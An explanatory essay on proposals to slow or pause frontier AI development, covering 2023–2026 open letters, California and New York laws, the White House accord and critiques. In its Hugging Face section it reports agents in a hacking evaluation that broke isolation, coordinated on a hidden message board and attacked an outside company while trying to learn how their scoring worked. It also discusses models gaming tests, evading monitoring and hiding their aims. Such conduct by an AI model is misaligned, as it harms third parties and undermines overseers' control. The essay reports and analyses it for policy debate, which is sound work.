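# Strict Government Oversight or a Pause in AI Development as Ways to Buy Time for Alignment Research

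## What does it mean to buy time for alignment research?

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems that are more capable than the people overseeing them. Some researchers think companies may build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Buying time means delaying those systems, usually through government action, so that researchers have more time to solve the problem. Proposals range from requiring official approval at each stage of a model's development to a worldwide stop on building more capable models.

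The debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The most serious worries are about superintelligence, AI that may come after them and far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading companies openly aim to build it.

### From training run to release

Training a frontier model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts after each batch of predictions to reduce errors. The pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it good answers, have people rate its replies, and set it tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must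 pass a test. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score.

Developing AI takes compute, the processing power used to train or run it. Engineers measure a training run's total compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus in November 2026 that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This is an outsider's estimate, but very few organisations can assemble resources on anything like that scale, which is why advocates of government action focus on training runs and the chips they require.

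Before customers see a new model, the company's own staff often use it to write code and run experiments. A law that applies only at release would not restrict this internal deployment. The company then releases the model, usually through an app or a paid connection for other firms' software. From then on, most of the computing is inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Some developers publish the model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model.

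### What alignment researchers are trying to do

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, but the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wanted. A model that tricks the test may earn the same reward as one that writes a correct program. This problem grows as models become more capable, because people struggle to check work they could not have done themselves, and because a capable model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Alignment researchers look for training methods that instil the intended aims and not just the appearance of them. They also need ways to find out whether they have succeeded, such as behavioural tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

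Most people in this debate see the timing as urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes how models already write software and analyse experiments for their developers while humans stay in charge. If humans were no longer involved, each generation of AI could speed up the development of the next. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks recursive self-improvement has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

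### The argument

The case for buying time has four premises:

1. The capabilities of frontier models are growing faster than the means to make them safe.
2. A failure with a sufficiently capable system could be irreversible.
3. Governments can slow the growth of capabilities.
4. Researchers can use the time gained to develop the missing means of safety.

If all four premises hold, governments have a strong reason to slow or pause frontier development. The reason is not conclusive, because delay would also postpone benefits such as medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later, and Amodei mentions this in the same essay in which he asks the industry to slow down. Anyone who accepts the premises still has to judge whether the reduction in risk justifies the delay.

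Much of the evidence that capabilities are advancing faster than safety comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. These employees see unreleased models and know the state of the safety work first-hand. They also have a stake in the companies that new rules would bind, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. The statement is good evidence that people building these systems are worried, but it does not measure the gap between capabilities and safety, and the signatories concede that the size of any acceleration is hard to predict.

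Irreversibility matters because engineers normally learn from accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in TIME in March 2023 that the key thresholds on the way to smarter-than-human AI may not be obvious, and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens at them. If he is right, people may recognise the decisive failure only when it is too late to correct. Amodei fears a nearer danger, that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That would be hugely expensive, but people could presumably still respond. Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He and Yudkowsky agree that the danger is real but disagree about whether careful engineering can handle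 it.

The standard argument for having governments slow AI development, rather than leaving it to companies, is that companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the public is hardly any safer because the rivals carry on. Anthropic's record illustrates this pressure. In 2023 the company promised to halt work that might be dangerous, but in 2026 it loosened the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. A few months later two of its leaders, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, wrote that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead." Some people still think companies needn't wait for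 governments. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, commented when he signed the July statement that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily.

A government can bind every company on its territory at once, and the US government has the legal power to delay a model's release in at least some cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities to be similar. Holding back a finished model differs from governing the training of the next one, and Nautilus reported in November 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Governments' slowness is another difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei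 compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

A slowdown buys time for alignment research only if it delays dangerous capabilities more than it delays safety methods. Suppose dangerous capabilities would arrive in year *C* and adequate safety methods in a later year *A*, leaving a dangerous gap of *A* − *C* years. Postponing *C* by three years shortens the gap by three years only if *A* stays the same. But alignment researchers may need the newest models to make progress, in which case the slowdown would postpone *A* too. If *A* is postponed by two years, the gap shrinks by only one.

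Amodei changed his mind about delaying AI development as models improved. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them was, he wrote, like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A delay then would have postponed the useful research along with the danger. He regards the models of 2026 as a rich object of study, and believes that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for more reliable day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and longer testing.

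### The range of measures

Governments could do anything from asking for paperwork to stopping the work altogether. From weakest to strictest, the main options are these:

| Measure | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish their safety plans, test results and serious incidents. |
| Testing before release | Developers or outside assessors test a finished model before customers get it. |
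| Approval at each checkpoint | Work stops at set points in a model's development until a public authority permits the next step. |
| Pacing | A rule slows the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. |
| National pause | One country stops its developers from building more capable frontier models until stated conditions hold. |
| International halt | The leading AI countries stop together and check one another's compliance. |

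A checkpoint here means a stage in development, not a saved copy of a model's weights. Requiring permission at a checkpoint is a form of approval regulation, which forbids a company from proceeding until it has made its case and an authority has examined the evidence and agreed. Disclosure and testing rules keep the usual default, under which a company may proceed unless someone finds a reason to intervene.

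Disclosure and testing buy little time by themselves, but they may produce evidence that later leads someone to delay a model. Approval requirements buy time when the evidence is poor or the authority is slow. Pacing rules and halts are intended to cause delay. This ranking is approximate, since an approval authority with very demanding standards could delay companies more than a lenient pacing rule would.

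Here, a halt means any stop to the development of more capable frontier models until stated conditions are met, and a pause means a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary. Neither requires people to stop using existing models.

### Public calls from 2023 to 2026

The first demand for a pause to reach a wide public came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable, and joined by all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, that would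 make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

The pause that FLI called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to stop AI research in general or take products off the market, and it conceded that the new regulatory bodies it proposed would take longer than six months to build. It suggested total training compute as a proxy for how powerful a model is. That proxy has become less certain as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that no publicly known law connects compute with results in reinforcement learning.

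More than 30,000 people signed the open letter calling for a six-month AI pause, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom." Yudkowsky refused to sign because, unlike most critics, he thought the letter asked for far too little, though he considered six months better than nothing.

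On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute released a shorter and stricter document, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on building superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

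The signatories do not agree on what they asked for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described it as only a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," in Chase Hardin's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Both readings are possible because the prohibition lasts until its conditions are met, and the text does not specify who decides when scientists have reached consensus or how to measure the public's consent.

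*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI lab employees published on 28 July 2026, asked for less. Its single request was that the US government support an international effort to build the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this let people sign even if they doubted that the time to intervene had come. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown. OpenAI was similarly guarded in endorsing the idea. Its reply, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future."

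Amodei went further in September. He wanted the slowing to begin, and proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, then coordination among democratic countries, then worldwide. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse, but it buys alignment researchers little time if the company keeps using the model internally to build a better one.

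On 30 November 2026 Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that he believes safe development is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by the United States alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties.

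## Why do critics say that current AI policy aims too low?

Most current rules for frontier AI developers require documents, such as a published safety plan, a report when a model is released, and a notice after a serious incident. Critics object that a company can meet all these requirements and still build a model that nobody can control.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model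 from the European market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and developers don't need permission to train a model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could happen, for example, because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about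 any "critical safety incident" within 15 days.

SB 53 also requires a company's framework to address risks from the company's internal use of its own models. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives no official the power to stop a training run or a release.

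SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties, because a company that breaks its own framework violates the law. But the company can still rewrite those promises without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same two thresholds as California's law and similar duties, but companies get only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. The state must agree to any change in the schedule for internal-use summaries. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's regulator can also write rules as needed, which California's agency largely cannot.

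The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This section of the law resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and contains nothing about whether the models are safe. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

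Both states started with tougher drafts. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 to address opposition and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The California Legislature's list of amendments shows that legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and that the public would originally have seen the risk assessments for internal use. In New York, the version that the governor first signed would have let the attorney general seek fines of up to $30 million and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something, according to JD Supra. The amended section on violations provides only for fines. The final act also lacks the third-party audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

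Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, which OpenAI groups with the California and New York laws as sharing the same core requirements.

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In August the leading companies met officials at the White House about the rules for frontier models, which the government kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary.

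Under the accord, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The signatories do acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

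### What the companies propose

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body backed by the US government. It would resemble FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The rule would apply to models from any country, with open or closed weights, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to comply.

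OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests some frontier models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments." If it missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to periodically examine developers, including their internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Federal law would then replace state laws on the same risks.

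Other companies accept more. Amodei's proposals, for instance, include a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

Finally, AI companies have their own policies. Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy", the first document of its kind, tied safety measures to its models' capabilities and included the pledge to pause that the company later abandoned. Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

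### Four tests

These measures differ greatly in legal force. They can be compared by asking whether each one binds developers before training starts, covers internal deployment, lets an authority stop the work, and binds every frontier developer.

| Measure | Before training? | Internal deployment? | Power to stop the work? | Every frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification only | In part; research and testing before marketing are exempt | Can remove a model from the EU market, cannot stop training | Only those that put models on the EU market |
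| California SB 53 | No | Yes, through the framework and confidential summaries | No, fines only | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | A filing of names, owners and contacts | Yes, as in California | No, fines only | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue, and only for models with a link to New York |
| White House accord | No | In part; companies monitor models during training and deployment | No | No, six volunteers |
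| Hassabis's standards body | No | No | Not at first; later it could keep a model off the US market | Voluntary at first, with exemptions later |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | Yes, through periodic outside assessments | No | Only those with the most capable models |
| Company policies | If the company chooses | If the company chooses | No outside authority | Each company binds only itself |

None of the powers in the table lets an authority prevent or interrupt a training run. The strongest, those of the European Commission and of Hassabis's body in its later form, concern whether a model can be on the market. A company that lost the right to sell a model could still use it to build the next one.

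Current policy covers internal deployment better than critics sometimes suggest. California's law requires companies to consider the risk that a model will get around their oversight. But the companies assess that risk themselves and send the state a summary.

The table leaves out one power that the US government has already used, the export controls that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them in June 2026, days after the models' launch. According to TechCentral, he did so because Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and, in one case, obtained working attack code. Anthropic had to comply overnight, and complained that the negotiations to restore the models had no rules or protocol. Officials can therefore act quickly, but they used a law meant for physical goods against models that customers were already using, and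 the episode gives little indication of when they would step in earlier.

### The critique

Miotti (2025) argues in *Taking control* against relying on measures like these. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, first wrote the paper with Akash Wasil for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Their main target was the responsible scaling policy, which they criticized mainly for where it places the burden of proof. Development continues under such a policy until someone shows that a model is dangerous, whereas operators in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have to show that a plant is safe before running it. Miotti and Wasil want governments to reverse the burden for AI, so that developers could not do the riskiest training without evidence of safety.

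They had four further complaints:

- Companies set their own rules and nobody enforces them.
- The safeguards that the most capable systems would need do not exist yet.
- A company that finds a dangerous capability does not have to say in advance what it will do.
- The tests cannot cover every dangerous capability, because nobody has a complete list.

Some of this criticism is out of date. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company responds to dangerous capabilities. But Miotti and Wasil correctly warned that scaling policies let a company drop its commitments if it thought a rival was behaving worse. In 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it loosened its pledge. The burden of proof is also unchanged, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a company to proceed unless it has broken a rule. Neither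 law sets a maximum level of risk for a model.

Critics also argue that the worst harm could come before release. A model that its developer uses internally may have access to the company's code, its chips and perhaps the training of its successor. If it is misaligned, it could sabotage safety work or copy its weights elsewhere before any customer has used it. OpenAI concedes much of this. It thinks recursive self-improvement, which would happen mainly inside companies, could become the most important frontier safety issue of the coming decade. Yet its blueprint ties CAISI's mandatory evaluation to public release. The periodic assessments are meant to fill the gap, but assessors would only pass their findings to CAISI, which could inform policymakers and couldn't order anyone to stop.

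Fines are a poor answer to catastrophic harm. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic damage at $1 billion, but its maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the full duties. More importantly, the fines punish failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework. A developer that met all these requirements and still caused a catastrophe would owe nothing under SB 53, although victims could sue under other laws. Larger fines would help with ordinary negligence, but nobody could collect them after a failure that killed most people or permanently removed human control.

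Disclosure has a different weakness, because it only helps if somebody acts on it. Suppose a company truthfully informs California that its newest model often evades internal monitoring. The Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it has no power under SB 53 to suspend the model. The public would learn less than officials, because the individual reports are confidential and the state's annual report combines them without naming companies.

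The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on AI alignment, goes further than most critics. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable under a "light-touch" approach much like today's, and favoured building the means for an international halt. In their view, adding audits or raising fines would not solve the main problem, because companies could still build systems that nobody knows how to control.

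This conclusion depends on how likely such systems are and how soon they might arrive, so a reader who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept it. The objection to fines and disclosure is more robust because it requires only that some failures could be irreversible.

### The Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

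The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them had joined the attack on another company. The agents were under pressure to score well, and they seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

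The mandatory pre-release test that Hassabis and OpenAI propose would not have prevented this breakout, because the agents escaped during a test. If governments require more testing of dangerous capabilities, companies will run more evaluations of this sort, and somebody will need to make sure that the agents can't get out.

SB 53 was already in force and required OpenAI to have a framework covering internal use, including the possibility of a model circumventing oversight, but this did not prevent the attack. The duty still has some value because the attorney general could fine OpenAI if it had broken its framework, though only after the attack.

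It is unclear whether OpenAI even had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Three of the four definitions in SB 53 require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and none of these appears in the published accounts. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A secret message board used by supposedly isolated agents might qualify, but the definition excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, and a lawyer could argue about whether the exclusion covers hacking the wrong target.

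If the duty did apply, and the deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, California would have received a report by 4 August. Under New York's 72-hour limit, had it been in force, the report would have been due by 23 July. Both dates are more than a week after the attack ended. Quick reports can help officials contain an ongoing attack, but only if the developer knows that its agents are responsible.

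The EU AI Act might have applied if OpenAI had already put the model on the market, but the Act's testing exemption would have excluded a model still in development.

Signatories of the White House accord promise to ensure that their models do "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." The promise adds little, since OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face in July. The outside audit is more useful, because an auditor who inspected OpenAI's test environment might have noticed that the agents could communicate with one another and reach outside systems. The periodic assessments in OpenAI's blueprint, published a few weeks before the attack, could have had the same effect. But the blueprint's duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models" and might not have covered an attack that came from a company's internal tests.

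Stricter rules would do more to prevent such attacks, but they would also restrict more AI development. Miotti and Wasil proposed banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP outside a single international project. Their cap would have prevented the attack because OpenAI could not have built such agents, at least not by the usual methods. It would also have outlawed every model that SB 53 covers, since the cap is a hundred times lower than the Californian threshold. A less drastic rule would require companies to get official permission before running large numbers of autonomous agents with hacking skills. That could have prevented the attack if the official had found the flaw in the isolation that OpenAI's staff missed.

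The case therefore supports the critics' view that current rules are too weak more than it supports a pause. Rules that start at release would have done nothing to prevent the attack, and the existing rules on internal use were too weak to stop it. But a well-enforced security standard for test environments might have been enough, and that is a much smaller demand than a pause. The only stop that followed was OpenAI's own decision to suspend some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

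### What the defenders reply

Some opponents of strict measures think the critics have the risk wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, like electricity, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt even very capable tools. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. In their view, governments can't sensibly weigh such a risk against the definite drawbacks of strict controls. They also worry that limiting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

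They would rather make society resilient, through policies that reduce uncertainty about the risks and through ordinary safety engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs and adding automatic cut-offs. The Hugging Face attack fits this advice quite well. Stricter limits on what the agents could reach would probably have prevented it, and the world recovered without much trouble.

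The attack also makes part of their position harder to defend. Hundreds of agents coordinated, without anyone's instruction, to attack a company unrelated to their task, so loss of control in this limited sense has now happened. The argument for a pause depends on the further claim that a loss of control could be permanent. The attack does not establish that, and the evidence for it remains indirect. Miotti and Wasil would answer that the evidence will always be indirect, because if a single failure could be fatal, direct proof would arrive too late to use.

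The disagreement depends on whether smaller accidents will give enough warning. If AI systems fail in visible and survivable ways before they can fail catastrophically, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can work, because people will notice the failures and fix their causes. If a capable system could hide its aims until it was too strong to stop, the small accidents might stop just as the danger grew. July's attack was a visible failure, so it is evidence that some warnings come, but it cannot show that there would be one from the most dangerous systems.

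A second group of defenders accepts that the risk may be grave and sees disclosure as the way to better rules. Legislators can't write a sensible approval standard without knowing which capabilities are emerging, how often safeguards fail and what good practice looks like. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature justifies incident reports by saying they let the government monitor and respond as dangerous capabilities appear. Many supporters saw the law as a first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI similarly sees CAISI as a way to give elected governments the knowledge they would need to make decisions about the pace of AI development.

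The public reports on the Hugging Face attack partly support this. Outsiders know about the message board and the 700 agents because OpenAI and METR published what they found. Anyone designing a rule on test environments can now use those details, whereas a legislature banning such tests in 2023 would have had to guess.

But those reports went well beyond what the state laws make public, and the laws are weakest on the most important evidence, companies' summaries of their internal risks. Companies write these summaries themselves, no auditor has to check them, and officials keep them confidential. The defenders' argument would be much stronger if the laws had kept the independent audits in earlier drafts. The first annual reports on incidents are also slow to arrive, with California's due from January 2027 and New York's a year later. If Amodei's September forecast of a far more damaging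 swarm is right, New York's first report will come out too late to help prevent it.

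## Would more time make advanced AI safer?

Some researchers doubt that any amount of time would make current methods safe enough for superintelligence. Supporters of a slowdown often take it for granted that more time would make advanced AI safer, since most hard problems can be solved with more work.

One of the most detailed plans for using the time comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. The aim, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, is to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Members of the project have also written about much shorter delays and why an extra year may be worth more at some stages of development than at others.

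### What people could do with more time

Some research has to happen in order because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose a team thinks a new training method will stop a model from cheating on its tests. The team has to train a model that way, test it, work out why it still cheats in some cases, change the method and train again. Hiring more people does little to speed up a training run already under way.

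People also need time to understand results. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen, lead author of *Plan A*, think this will still limit progress even when AI does most of the research. They drafted a roadmap for a responsible AI company, which another writer condensed in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They argue that beyond a certain level, smarter AI systems would not produce more usable safety research, because the company would have to hold those systems back until people understood the work well enough to check it.

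A slowdown would also let researchers learn more from existing models. Companies replace their frontier models so often that a team may spend a year working out how one behaves, and by then it is outdated. If new models came out less often, the findings would stay relevant for longer, and other teams would have time to repeat the work and find its mistakes.

Slower AI progress would reduce how much researchers have to make safe at once. A monitoring method that catches one generation of models misbehaving may miss misbehavior in the next, especially if the jump is large. With smaller steps, developers have a better chance of noticing that a method is failing before the failure is dangerous. They can also use safer designs that are less efficient. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. No company in a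 race wants to adopt those alone, but companies under a common limit on risk would have a reason to adopt them together.

Finally, governments and companies could use the time to prepare. AI Futures Project thinks American AI companies are far from able to protect their models against a hostile state, and suggests that they improve security as fast as possible while capabilities grow slowly. Legislators could write rules, and agencies could hire people who understand the models. This preparation requires a plan, though, because a government that hasn't decided what to build will not be much readier after six months.

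### Why hiring more researchers is not enough

If alignment research is short of time, governments and companies could try funding more of it instead of delaying AI. How well that works depends on how much of the research is serial, meaning each step has to wait for the one before. The toy calculation below uses invented numbers.

Suppose the remaining research would take the present workforce ten years, that 40% of it is serial, and that any number of people can share the rest. With ten times as many researchers, the serial part still takes four years, while the shared part shrinks from six years to 0.6. The speed-up is

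1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 2.2

so the work takes 4.6 years instead of ten.

| Size of workforce | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Present size | 10 years | 1 |
| Twice as large | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Ten times as large | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| A hundred times as large | 4.06 years | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 2.5 |

Now suppose dangerous systems would arrive in three years. No amount of hiring would finish the research in time, because the serial part alone takes four. If governments postponed the systems by two years, the tenfold workforce would finish with a few months to spare, provided the slowdown did not also slow the research. The present workforce would still be five years late, so delay and funding are both necessary in this example.

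Nobody knows how much alignment research remains, or what share of it has to be done in sequence. If only 5% did, ten times as many researchers would finish in about a year and a half, and hiring would help more than a delay. The calculation also assumes that researchers are taking the right approach. If they are missing an essential idea, the number of researchers and the years available are not a reliable guide to when someone will have it.

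### Does the research need the newest models?

In 2023, AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause partly because alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought that earlier work done without them, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led researchers into dead ends that still confused the field. Daniel Filan objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction of modern alignment research. Scott Alexander, who described the dispute in *Pause For Thought* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points, but that most of his guesses about practice now seemed outdated.

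Belrose's objection was strong in 2023, when a halt would have left researchers with GPT-4. It is weaker now because a halt in late 2026 would leave them with systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which give them much more to study. Amodei changed his mind about delay for the same reason.

The objection would become stronger again if a halt lasted for many years. Some failures may appear only in more capable models, such as a system that hides its aims from every available test. Researchers can deliberately train misaligned models to study under tight security, as *Plan A* proposes, but these may behave differently from models that became misaligned by accident. Eventually researchers would probably learn less from another year with the same models than from a cautious step to slightly better ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China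 would therefore set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together, rather than freeze capabilities for the whole period.

Belrose also worried that safety research would need official approval in case it improved capabilities, and that this would slow it much as drug regulation slows medical research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to separate safety work from capabilities work for an exemption, because most research will probably be a mixture of both. A badly written rule could delay safety methods along with the danger and waste much of the time it was meant to provide.

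### When is a year worth most?

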